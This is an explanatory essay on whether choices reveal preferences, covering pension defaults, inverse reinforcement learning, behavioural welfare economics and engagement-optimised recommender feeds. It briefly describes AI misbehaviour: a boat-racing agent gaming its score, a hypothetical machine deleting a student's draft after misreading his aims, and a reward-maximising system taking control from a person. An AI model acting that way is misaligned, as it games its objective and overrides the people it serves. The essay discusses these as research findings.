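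*Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi, Madrian and colleagues, 2024), a review, reports that automatic enrolment at one company raised participation from 37 to 86 per cent among employees who had been there for 3 to 15 months. Nearly two-thirds of those enrolled automatically stayed in the plan and kept both the default contribution rate and the default fund. Yet very few employees hired before automatic enrolment had chosen that combination themselves.

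Employees hired a year apart tended to keep different pension defaults, with no apparent reason for their preferences to differ so much, so keeping the default probably didn't show a preference for it. Madrian and Shea give two more likely explanations. One is inertia. The other is that many employees took the default as investment advice from the company. If so, the default changed what they believed about their options.

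Beshears and colleagues describe another company that raised its default rate from 3 to 6 per cent of pay. Among employees with 15 to 24 months' service, the shares at each rate were as follows:

| Default rate | Employees contributing 3% | Employees contributing 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 28% | 24% |
| 6% | 4% | 49% |

An economist could still find a consistent preference here by including the effort in the description of each option. An employee who stays at 3 per cent would then prefer "3 per cent and no paperwork" to "6 per cent and a form to fill in". That may be true, but it is a preference about forms as well as pensions, so the company couldn't infer from it which rate she would pick if both took the same effort.

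The review also describes a large employer that required its staff to state a contribution rate by a deadline, and later switched to enrolling only those who signed up. Among employees who had been at the company for three months, participation was 28 percentage points higher when they had been required to decide. Employees under the sign-up system took two and a half years to reach the same level. It seems that many people who hadn't joined were putting it off, so their absence from the plan was poor evidence that they didn't want to be in it.

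Employees may still have had preferences about saving, and some who stayed in the plan may not have wanted to be there. Those who opted out of automatic enrolment had to act, so their choice is better evidence of what they wanted than the inaction of those who stayed, though they may have misunderstood the plan. Defaults also lose some of their effect over time. At other large employers, automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points after six months, but by 31 to 34 points after three years.

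### Economics without psychology

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), who know these objections well, defend revealed preference theory in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They hold that economists should leave psychology and brain science to others. They write that no physical examination can identify how averse someone is to risk, and that only choices can reveal it (quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion, 2015). Suppose a brain scan inspires a new theory of saving. Economists can test the theory by observing choices if it predicts different ones from the old theory, and they regard the change as empty if it doesn't, so the scan itself no longer matters in either case.

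This is a reasonable rule for many purposes. For example, a government can often forecast how much a tax will reduce sales of sugary drinks without settling why people like sugar.

The rule that only choices count as evidence is harder to accept for all of economics. *How mindless is standard economics really?* argues against Gul and Pesendorfer that standard economics contains claims no choice procedure could reveal, and that economists already make meaningful use of other evidence. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare preferences and beliefs with electrons, which physicists treat as real although they are also unobservable. On their view, a preference is something in the chooser that helps produce the choice, rather than another name for the choice.

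In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021), the philosopher Johanna Thoma defends revealed preference theory without claiming that mental states are unreal or beyond the reach of science. Thoma begins by noting that people choose from habit, on impulse, from a sense of duty or after careful calculation. If a "preference" is only a pattern in what someone does or would choose, economists can use one model for all of these cases. Researchers have applied the same kind of model to rats and pigeons.

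She also doubts that the preferences in economic models exist in people's heads. In one of her examples, a woman drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To represent these choices as consistent, a model has to include a preference for coffee on days without a meeting and tea on days with one. The woman probably never formed that preference. She likes coffee, and on the second morning she was worried about her nerves.

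Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that economists have to consider a person's beliefs when they describe her options. Tony, for instance, was choosing among the restaurants he thought were open, and Vesuvio wasn't one of them. Hausman replies that we then can't learn what Tony's options were by watching him. Schwarz thinks the concession is too small, because a diner might only suspect that Vesuvio is closed. What he does will then depend on how strong his suspicion is and how much he would mind a wasted walk.

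Critics have also complained that, if preferring is just choosing, then "she ordered the falafel because she preferred it" means that she ordered it because she ordered it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, responds that an explanation can work by bringing many separate choices under one pattern, even if it doesn't identify a cause. Beck, who isn't persuaded by the revival of the theory, argues that one can define a preference as whatever mental state plays a certain role in causing choices, and leave open how the brain produces it. Economists could then ignore the psychological details, as Thoma wants, and preferences could still cause choices.

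The app's team gains very little even if Thoma is right. In *Reply to Hausman* (2023) she recommends that economists first describe the patterns in people's choices and then ask which mental states best explain them. The team's claim that viewers want the new feed is one such explanation, and finding the pattern in their viewing doesn't establish it.

### From predicting a choice to judging it good

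The word "prefer" can make the team's argument look stronger than it is. If "users prefer the new feed" means only that they choose to watch more when they have it, the test shows this, but the team then has to infer that users are better off from that fact alone. If it means that users judge the new feed to be better, the claim that they are better off is more plausible, but the team needs evidence about what users believed, what else they could have watched and why they kept watching. The argument sounds convincing to someone who reads "prefer" as "choose" when accepting the claim about the feed, and as "judge better" when concluding that users are better off.

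Sen warned in 1977 that economists used the word "preference" both for what a person chooses and for what makes her better off. Hausman disagrees with him about what economists mean by the word, but he also separates preference from personal benefit. Someone may prefer that the Republicans win the Senate while correctly believing that the result will make no difference to her own life, so satisfying her preference wouldn't make her better off.

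A utility function can predict people's choices accurately without measuring how good those choices are for them. Suppose two viewers make the same choices from every screen. One watches until midnight because she is enjoying herself, the other because he dreads going to bed, and he feels worse every evening. The same function represents them both and predicts their next choices equally well, so it can't be a measure of how well their evenings are going. To treat it as one, the team would have to assume that people choose what is good for them, and the choices themselves don't support that assumption.

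The pension research raises the same problem. Many employees who leave a company take money out of its plan early. Beshears and colleagues report that the long-run effect of automatic enrolment on saving at four large employers falls from the equivalent of 2.2 per cent of pay to 0.6 per cent once they account for these withdrawals, for late joiners catching up and for forfeited employer contributions. A good model of such withdrawals could help a fund decide how much cash to keep, but it wouldn't show whether withdrawing the money was a mistake. An employee who has just lost her job may need it for rent, and that may be the best use of her savings.

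## Can preferences be recovered by correcting for human error?

When a viewer watches a sixth video at midnight, her choice depends both on what she wants and on how well she acts on it. She may love the videos, or she may have meant to go to bed an hour ago. If a designer knew how people make mistakes, he could perhaps correct the viewing data for those mistakes and infer what people prefer. AI researchers have tried to do this with algorithms, and economists have tried something similar in measuring welfare.

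### Behaviour in, reward out

In reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Good reward functions are hard to write. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, one program kept circling and crashing instead of finishing the course, because that earned a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. In theory, engineers could use this method to learn what people want by watching them.

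To do this, they need an assumption about how behaviour depends on wants. They could assume that people always take the best action, but a single slip would then mislead them. Many researchers instead assume that people are "noisily rational":

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The value of an action is the total reward the person can expect if she takes it. Suppose going to bed is worth 2 to a viewer and watching another video is worth 1. If β is 0, she chooses at random. If β is 1, she goes to bed on 73 per cent of evenings, and if β is 3, she does so on 95 per cent.

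β stands for how reliably someone gets what she wants. Researchers assume that it is positive, meaning that people choose better actions more often than worse ones and make large mistakes less often than small ones. They can't confirm this from a log of choices. If a viewer watches another video on 73 per cent of evenings, β could be 1 and the video worth 1 more to her than going to bed, or β could be 0.5 and the video worth 2 more. β could also be −1 and the video worth 1 *less*, in which case she tends to pick what she values less.

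Many human errors aren't random. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, mention someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats this person's errors as random noise may predict their smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

Correcting for the wrong error can also mislead. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. He probably underestimated the work. But an analyst who assumes that he overvalues the near future may conclude that he enjoys long nights of writing. A machine that accepted this conclusion might delete his draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

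### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether any amount of observation could separate a person's aims from her errors. They assume that the observer knows her whole policy π, which is what she would do in every possible situation. They describe her using a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and so contains all her good sense, bad habits and blind spots. A pair (p, R) is a possible explanation of her policy if p(R) = π.

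Theorem 1 states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π. For example, we can explain why someone watches cookery videos until midnight by claiming that her only wish is to sing opera, and that she would watch the videos whatever she wished.

Nobody would believe this, but to reject it we need an assumption about how people's wants affect what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann's Lemma 6 gives three very simple pairs that fit any policy at all:

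- Every action has a reward of 0, and the planner ignores rewards and produces the policy anyway.
- Whatever the person does has a reward of 1 and everything else has 0, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- Whatever the person does has a reward of −1 and everything else has 0, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.

In the video app, these pairs describe a drifter with no aims, a rational fan and a contrarian who acts against every aim she has. We can add an impulsive viewer, who is the sort of person most of us would think of first:

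| Viewer | What she wants | How she chooses | What would suit her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan | To watch what she watches | Picks what she wants most | The next video, straight away |
| Impulsive viewer | To stop and go to sleep | Picks whatever tempts her now | A feed that stops |
| Contrarian | Anything but what she does | Picks what she wants least | Having no choice |
| Drifter | Nothing | Follows a routine | It makes no difference |

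All four explanations would produce the same log. The app's team couldn't tell them apart with another experiment, such as switching off autoplay, because the theorem already allows for the viewer's behaviour in every situation. We can adjust each explanation to fit whatever she does.

The possible harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever a system does, its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function. Suppose the unluckiest viewer would lose 10 points of value from the worst feed. Then, for any feed the team could build, a viewer with some set of aims consistent with the log would lose at least 5.

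### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several theories fit the same data, doesn't rule out the contrarian. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

If a planner and a reward function together explain a policy, applying the planner to the reward function gives that policy, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. We can write the fan, the contrarian or the drifter by adding a few lines of code to the policy, so all three are close to the minimum complexity.

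A believable explanation is probably longer, since it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would need this kind of detail for every bias. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the believable explanation is longer. They also assume a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could invent a language in which that explanation is very short.

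Their case doesn't depend on the conjecture, however. If we reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner seek low rewards instead of high ones, the behaviour stays the same and the program gets only slightly longer. So even if we favour simple explanations, we can't determine whether a viewer wants to watch videos or avoid them.

Armstrong and Mindermann call their result an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". This seems not quite right, because what a viewer wants is also a fact about her, though the theorem shows that behaviour alone doesn't reveal it. The value judgement is in deciding which of her conflicting wants to count as her aim. At midnight the impulsive viewer wants the next video, and she also wants to be rested tomorrow. Calling the first a lapse and the second her real preference is a judgement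 of this kind.

### What people already agree on

An obvious reply is that people can rule out the contrarian in practice, because they constantly judge what others are trying to do and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often match. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people do this, and conclude that they must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. These "normative assumptions", as the paper calls them, include beliefs about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair", since a few modest assumptions might be enough to infer the rest from data.

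This is a good answer to someone who thinks we can never know what anybody wants, because any sensible assumption about people excludes the contrarian and the drifter. But a product team is far more likely to argue about whether its late-night viewers are fans or are watching on impulse, and people agree much less about that kind of question. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

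Evidence about how a person reasons might also help to recover their preferences. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he is betting as if his were stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think she has the better hand. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. She makes the same move in both cases, though her aims are opposite. If we could read her reasoning, we could tell these aims apart by seeing whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But we would first have to know which brain activity represents expecting to win.

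### Teaching a machine about mistakes

Evans and colleagues chose two kinds of error in advance and built them into a model. One is false belief, such as thinking a closed restaurant is open. The other is hyperbolic discounting, where a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and k sets how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 1, a step is an hour, the next video is worth 4 now, and a good night's sleep is worth 6 an hour later. At the moment of choice, the video counts for 4 and the sleep for 3, so the viewer watches. Six hours earlier, the video counted for 4/7 (about 0.57) and the sleep for 6/8 (0.75), so she planned to go to bed.

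In the main example from Evans and colleagues, a character walks through a small town to get lunch on three days. He goes to a doughnut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once, by a longer route that doesn't pass the doughnut shop. A model that left out impatience would imply that he prefers doughnuts. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the café, because the long route makes sense if he was avoiding temptation.

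They compared this with the judgements of 50 people, 54 per cent of whom said that the character preferred the café. With the stated margin of 7 percentage points, this is compatible with an even split, so it is weak evidence that people reason as the model does. The model also assumes that the character's real preference is the one he would have without discounting, which gives what he wants when he plans his lunch priority over what he wants when he smells the doughnuts. Most dieters would usually agree with that assumption, but his walks didn't establish it.

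Shah and colleagues tried to avoid listing errors in advance. They trained a neural network to learn how a person plans and what the person wants, using simulated people who moved around small grids looking for rewards. Some of these were short-sighted, impatient, overconfident or too cautious, and some also made random errors. The researchers measured how much of the available reward a machine would collect if it pursued the aims that the network had attributed to each one:

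| Assumption about the simulated person | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Always chooses optimally | 67.0% |
| Is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Has an unknown bias, but we know the aims in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Has an unknown bias, but is close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Has an unknown bias, and may be far from optimal | 2.6% |

Learning the bias helped as long as the researchers also assumed that the person was fairly competent, or already knew what the person wanted in some cases. Without either assumption, the system learned almost nothing about what people wanted, although it was very good at predicting their behaviour. For simulated people who chose optimally, it predicted 72.4 per cent of moves on new grids, compared with 63.6 per cent for the version that assumed near-optimal choice. A team that chose between the two versions by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked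 the one that was useless for identifying people's aims.

All the learning methods also assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may have different biases in different areas of life. They also found that the errors from using a neural network to approximate planning outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. They didn't test the methods on real people, and would have had no independent way to check those people's aims.

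Knowing someone's bias can even make her aims easier to infer than if she were rational. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a grid with a dangerous hole between a person and two prizes. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever prize is bigger, so we can't tell which one she prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the prize she likes more, but we can infer her preference from that move only if we already know she is over-optimistic.

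### Reasons and motives

Another way to look beyond behaviour is to ask people why they chose as they did. In 2020 the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân consulted 1,376 people about energy policy. Each of them divided 100 points among six options, and 876 wrote at least one reason. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, used these responses to estimate how each person ranked five values, including cost-effectiveness, nature and self-determination. When someone's points and reasons suggested different values, the researchers gave priority to the reasons, based on a philosophical view that people who value something will treat it as a reason when they deliberate.

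Two evaluators read the participants' answers and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. On the comparisons where the evaluators agreed, the best method that combined points and reasons matched them 2.64 times as well as a method that used points alone. This figure overstates the combined method's advantage. The points-only method began with a table that linked cost-effectiveness to all six options, so cost-effectiveness ranked first for everybody, however they divided their points. The evaluators had also read the written reasons, and they agreed on only 45 per cent of the 269 comparisons they both made. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that asking the participants themselves would be better.

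Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, tried to infer people's motives without asking for their reasons. Their software took screenshots of people's computer use for at least four days. Language models described what each person was doing, grouped activities that seemed to recur or conflict, suggested motives behind them, and then looked for patterns across days. Nine participants rated these inferred motives on a scale from −3 to 3, along with statements from an earlier system that mostly described what they did. For revealing something important about who the participants were, the motives scored 1.17 and the earlier system's statements −0.37. For accuracy, the motives scored 1.30 and the statements 1.72, but this difference was not statistically significant in so small a group.

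The researchers then used the motives to guide an AI assistant. Twelve other people rated how well its suggestions addressed their underlying needs, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.60, compared with 3.84 for an assistant given information only about the task. People found the two equally useful in the short term. The results are encouraging, but they depend on people being able to recognise their own motives when they read them.

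One participant's experience shows how software can introduce a value judgement. The software detected that he spent time cooking with friends that he could have spent on research, and presented this as a problem. He briefly wondered whether his life was "in disarray because I cook too much". He agreed that cooking and research competed for his time, but not that he should cook less. Zhao and colleagues classify the software's judgement as an incorrect normative conclusion and warn about paternalism.

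The same worry applies to any system that acts on its own assumptions about people's errors. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a machine aims only to satisfy a person's reward function, and the person pursues it badly, the machine can satisfy it better by taking control away from her. They note that their mathematics doesn't yet include anything like self-determination. A designer who thinks people should run their own lives, even when they do it badly, has to add that value separately.

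### The economists' version

Behavioural welfare economics tries to judge how well off people are when their choices are inconsistent. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose a way to do this without guessing at hidden aims. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. They describe the first option as "unambiguously chosen" over the second.

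The rule can handle some choices that form a circle. Ana picked cookery over football, football over news, and news over cookery. Suppose she picks cookery when all three are on the screen. This breaks the circle, because she has chosen cookery with news available, so news is no longer unambiguously chosen over cookery. Under weak assumptions, this always happens. Bernheim and Rangel also show that no other rule that never overrules a person's choices can rank more options than theirs.

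Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't directly apply to the rule, because the rule doesn't attribute a reward function to anyone. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, which summarises the approach, presents this as an advantage, since economists don't have to make assumptions about people's objectives that they may be unable to check. But the rule still assumes that a person's consistent choices are good for her. If the smoker who wishes to quit lights a cigarette whenever she has one, smoking is unambiguously chosen over not smoking, and the rule counts it as better for her.

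In other cases the rule gives no answer. Suppose a viewer keeps watching when the next video starts automatically, but stops when she has to tap the screen. She has chosen each option while the other was available, so the rule ranks neither above the other, and the team still doesn't know which design is better for her. Bernheim and Rangel accept that their criterion doesn't settle every case, and say that it allows "principled refinements". An economist could ignore her choices under automatic play because she wasn't paying attention, and conclude that stopping is better. Or he could ignore her choices when she had to tap because the effort put her off, and conclude that watching is better. Either way, he is making a normative assumption about which choices express what she wants.

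Many behavioural economists try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this "preference purification" and argue that it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The objection has less force against Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule, which uses choices without correcting them, than against refinements that discard some choices as errors. For example, an employee might keep whichever pension contribution rate was the default. An economist purifying her preferences would try to work out which rate she would choose if defaults didn't influence her. But she may have made no reasoning mistake, and there may be no rate that she has wanted all along.

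*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which is reasoning well, from structural rationality, which is having attitudes that fit together. On this account, economists can ask what a person would prefer if her attitudes were coherent, which answers the objection that purification assumes a perfect reasoner hidden inside her. But attitudes can usually be made coherent in more than one way. The impulsive viewer could become coherent by going to bed when she planned to, or by no longer minding that she stays up.

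## Does heavier use show that a product serves its users?

Companies often take longer use as a sign that a product has improved. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports tests of a new recommendation method at Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images. It treats a rise in total time spent as supporting evidence that the method improves the quality of engagement. But people may use a product more because they find it harder to stop, as the plaintiff's lawyer suggested to Mark Zuckerberg in Los Angeles.

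*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest has eaten nearly all the potato crisps, and the host must decide whether to refill the bowl. She may love crisps and want more, or she may hope he moves the bowl away, even though she will keep eating if he doesn't. If she had emptied a bowl of salad instead, he could refill it without worrying.

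Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their mathematical model that the platform, like the host, means well. Its only goal is to make its users happy, but it can still make them worse off because it observes only how much they consume.

### Two ways to get from five videos to six

Kleinberg and colleagues treat each user as two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts to the video in front of it. "System 2" thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. Four quantities describe a session:

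- v is the average value to system 2 of each video the user still wants to watch.
- W is the value of what she would otherwise do with the time, such as sleeping.
- q is the chance, after each video, that she still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the "span" of her interest.
- p is the chance that a video hooks system 1, so that she goes straight on to the next one without deciding to. They call this "moreishness".

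A session has two stages. In the first, she wants to be there. Her chance of being done after each video is 1 − q, so this stage lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and she gains v − W from each. In the second stage she has had enough, but she can't leave until a video fails to hook her. This takes another p/(1 − p) videos on average. They are worth nothing to system 2, and each costs her W in lost time. Adding the stages together gives:

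Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Utility here is the session's value to system 2, compared with doing something else. If the second formula gives a negative number, the user doesn't open the app, so her session length and utility are both zero.

Suppose W is 1, v is 1.5, q is 0.8 and p is 0. The user watches 5 videos on average, and her utility is 2.5. Now suppose that engineers build two new feeds. One holds her interest for longer, and the other is harder to stop watching:

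| Feed | q | p | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old feed | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |

An A/B test of either new feed would produce the same result the video app's team got, a rise from 5 videos to 6, even though the first feed makes the user better off and the second makes her worse off.

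More detailed records of session length don't necessarily help. If v is 4, a feed with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 is worth 14 to the user, and one with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 is worth 2. But both feeds produce the same proportions of short and long sessions, because p and q affect session length in the same way.

Sessions can also get longer while the user benefits less, even when system 1 plays no part. Someone who wants to fix a tap may have to watch a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. If q rises to 5/6 but v falls to 1.3, she watches 6 videos and her utility drops to 1.8. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the feed with the longest sessions is worse for the user than the best feed, it is either more moreish or holds her interest for longer while giving her less per video.

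They also prove that engagement can be a good guide. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, the feed with the longest sessions is nearly the best one for the user. A team that relies on session length is therefore assuming that its content meets these conditions, which it can't check by measuring session length.

### A reminder to go to sleep

A recent experiment shows how hard it can be to interpret a rise in use. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a large short-video platform's campaign to reduce late-night use. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform gave extra prominence between 1 and 5 a.m. to short videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest. The group's late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign week, and its total use rose by 2.18 per cent. The effect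 persisted for weeks after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues think the platform's recommendation system had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to find out that they liked them. When these people responded to the sleep reminders, the system learned from this and recommended more similar videos. On this account, the campaign corrected the system's estimate of users' "true preferences" and matched people with content better.

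Luo and colleagues also describe the campaign as a well-being measure that backfired. Both descriptions could be right if a good match is simply one that people respond to. But a viewer still watching celebrities at three in the morning may be enjoying herself more than before, or may be finding it harder to put the phone down. In the model, the new videos could have raised v, q or p. The randomised test is strong evidence that the campaign caused the increase in use, but it doesn't show which of these changed.

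### Quitting without warning

Kleinberg and colleagues use the model to explain why someone might suddenly quit an app that she has been using more and more. Suppose the engineers keep making the feed more moreish and change nothing else. When p reaches 2/3, the user watches 7 videos and her utility is 0.5. When p reaches 5/7, she watches 7.5 videos and her utility is zero. If p rises any further, opening the app is no longer worth it, so she stops, and her session length drops from 7.5 videos to 0.

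Each change that lengthens sessions looks like an improvement to the team until the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only moreishness varies, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a utility of zero. They compare the user who quits to people who go "cold turkey" and publicly announce that they are deleting their accounts, and note that these people are often the heaviest users.

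A real app has many users with different things to do instead, so they wouldn't all leave at once. Suppose a second user has a W of 1.2, because she has a good book by her bed. When p is 0, both users open the app and watch 5 videos each. When p is 0.6, the second user stays away and the first watches 6.5. A team that looks only at the sessions people start would count this as a success because the average session is longer, even though half of the users have gone and total viewing has dropped from 10 videos to 6.5.

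### Data that could tell the cases apart

Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms count how many people use the product and how often, as well as how long they stay. In their model, System 2 decides whether to open the app, so a return visit is better evidence of benefit than a long session. This gives some support to Bing's decision to judge its experiments by sessions per user.

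A platform could also ask people how much they had wanted to watch. A user of the harder-to-stop feed would say 5 videos on average but would have watched 6, and from the extra video the platform could infer that p is 0.5. Or it could ask people after each session how satisfied they were with the time they spent. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching.

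Design changes can provide further clues. When a feed suggests a break, users who are still interested will carry on, but those who are only hooked may take the chance to leave. If many leave at that point, the feed is probably moreish. Likewise, if autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably harder to stop watching.

These tests depend on an assumption about how a break or an automatic start affects people. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that such conclusions "cannot be inferred from data alone". A user might leave after a break because it annoyed her, in which case her leaving is not evidence that she was hooked.

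Minimising unwanted viewing would not be a sensible aim for a platform either, because a person who never opens the app has no unwanted viewing. If the videos that are harder to stop watching are also much better, someone may watch one more than she meant to and still have a better evening than with the others.

### Which side of the user counts

The model measures utility by system 2's preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues say they regard these as the individual's "actual" preferences, and system 1's impulses as interfering with them. This is a normative assumption, like the earlier assumption that a dieter's real preference is the one he has before he smells the doughnuts.

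The assumption affects the user's calculated utility. With the harder-to-stop feed, she watches one video after she has had enough, and the model counts this as a loss of 1. Suppose system 1 gets 1.2 worth of enjoyment from that video. Counting this enjoyment too, with no change in her behaviour, raises her utility to 2.7 and makes the feed better for her than the old one.

Product teams have good reasons to favour system 2. People often regret what they did on impulse, and they usually consider more of their lives when they plan than when they react. But plans can be too strict. Someone who meant to go to bed at ten may be glad the next day that she stayed up to see the end of a match, yet a team that always favoured the earlier plan would count her evening as a failure.

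### Paying for a limit

People sometimes try to limit their own use of a platform, which is evidence that they don't want all the use it records. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 field experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that measured their phone use. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily time limits on particular apps, with new limits taking effect the next day. The tool was optional, but 89 per cent of the group used it, and the group's social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, people in the group were willing to pay $4.20 for three more weeks with the tool.

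A viewer who wants every video she watches has no reason to pay for something that will stop her watching. The fact that some viewers do pay therefore counts against the view that people's use simply shows what they want.

The researchers also paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, its members still used social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Allcott and colleagues take this as a sign of habit formation, in which using something now makes a person use it more later. Practising the piano can also become a habit, so habit formation isn't necessarily bad, but it increases overuse when people have trouble stopping.

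They estimate, from an economic model fitted to these results, that participants would have used social media 31 per cent less, or 48 minutes a day, without self-control problems. These problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. In a survey before the experiment, about 42 per cent expressed no wish to change how long they spent on their phones, and about 40 per cent wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. A rise in average use could therefore come from people who are content with how much they use a product, or from people who already wish they used it less.

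Participants also kept underestimating how much they would use their phones. This is a problem for Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which assumes that users know roughly how a session will go before they open the app. Suppose p is really 0.8 but the user thinks it is 0.5. She expects the session to be worth 1.5 to her, so she opens the app, but she watches 9 videos and ends up with a utility of −1.5. If she never learns, she may keep doing this every night. Her return visits would show only that she expects to benefit.

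### Are people better off when they use it less?

Cutting heavy use by more than a third did not hurt people, which suggests that the extra use had not been doing them a great deal of good. Allcott and colleagues found that the people they paid to cut back scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being. (A standard deviation measures how far people's scores typically lie from the average.) This gain is small, about 25 to 40 per cent of the effect of psychological treatments such as self-help therapy, and it came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. The researchers found no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety, and the gain from the time limits was too small to distinguish from chance.

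In other experiments they cite, people who gave up Facebook for four weeks also improved by 0.09 standard deviations, and those who gave up Facebook or Instagram for an additional five weeks improved by about 0.05. The evidence suggests that many people could use these products much less without being worse off, at least for a few weeks, but not that the products make the average adult miserable.

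Allcott and colleagues also give figures that favour the platforms. They estimate that excess use costs each person about $4.62 over three weeks, or some $20 billion a year across all American users. But they cite estimates that individual platforms produce between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. People can use a product more than they would like and still benefit a lot from it.

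However, economists usually estimate consumer surplus from how much people would pay for a product or demand to give it up. This method still infers benefit from choices, though more considered ones than whether to watch another video. These particular estimates also leave out much of the harm or good that one person's use does to others.

The experiment is a limited guide to today's apps. It took place before short videos became so widespread, and the participants were all adults recruited through Facebook advertisements. The researchers also led people through setting limits, and fewer would probably have set them if the option had only been available in a menu.

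Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but, choosing in advance, would prefer not to have it. They call a feature engaging if people would want it in advance too. Both kinds increase the time people spend, but only engaging features make them better off in the long run. This distinction is close to the one between raising p and raising q, with the advantage that a company can test it by letting people choose tomorrow's settings today. It still relies on the assumption that choices made in advance are the ones that count.

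### What people want to be shown

Researchers can also check whether an engagement-based feed serves its users by asking them about the posts in it. Twitter had found in its own tests that people spent more time on the site when an algorithm ranked posts by predicted engagement than when they saw the latest posts from accounts they followed. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined whether people also preferred the posts the algorithm chose.

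In February 2023, researchers collected two sets of posts for each of 806 American users. One contained the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown the user, and the other the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The participants then read all the posts in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see posts like it.

Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement did track what they said they wanted, but only weakly. For political posts, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations *lower*. Posts chosen by the algorithm also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and made readers feel angrier, though also a little happier.

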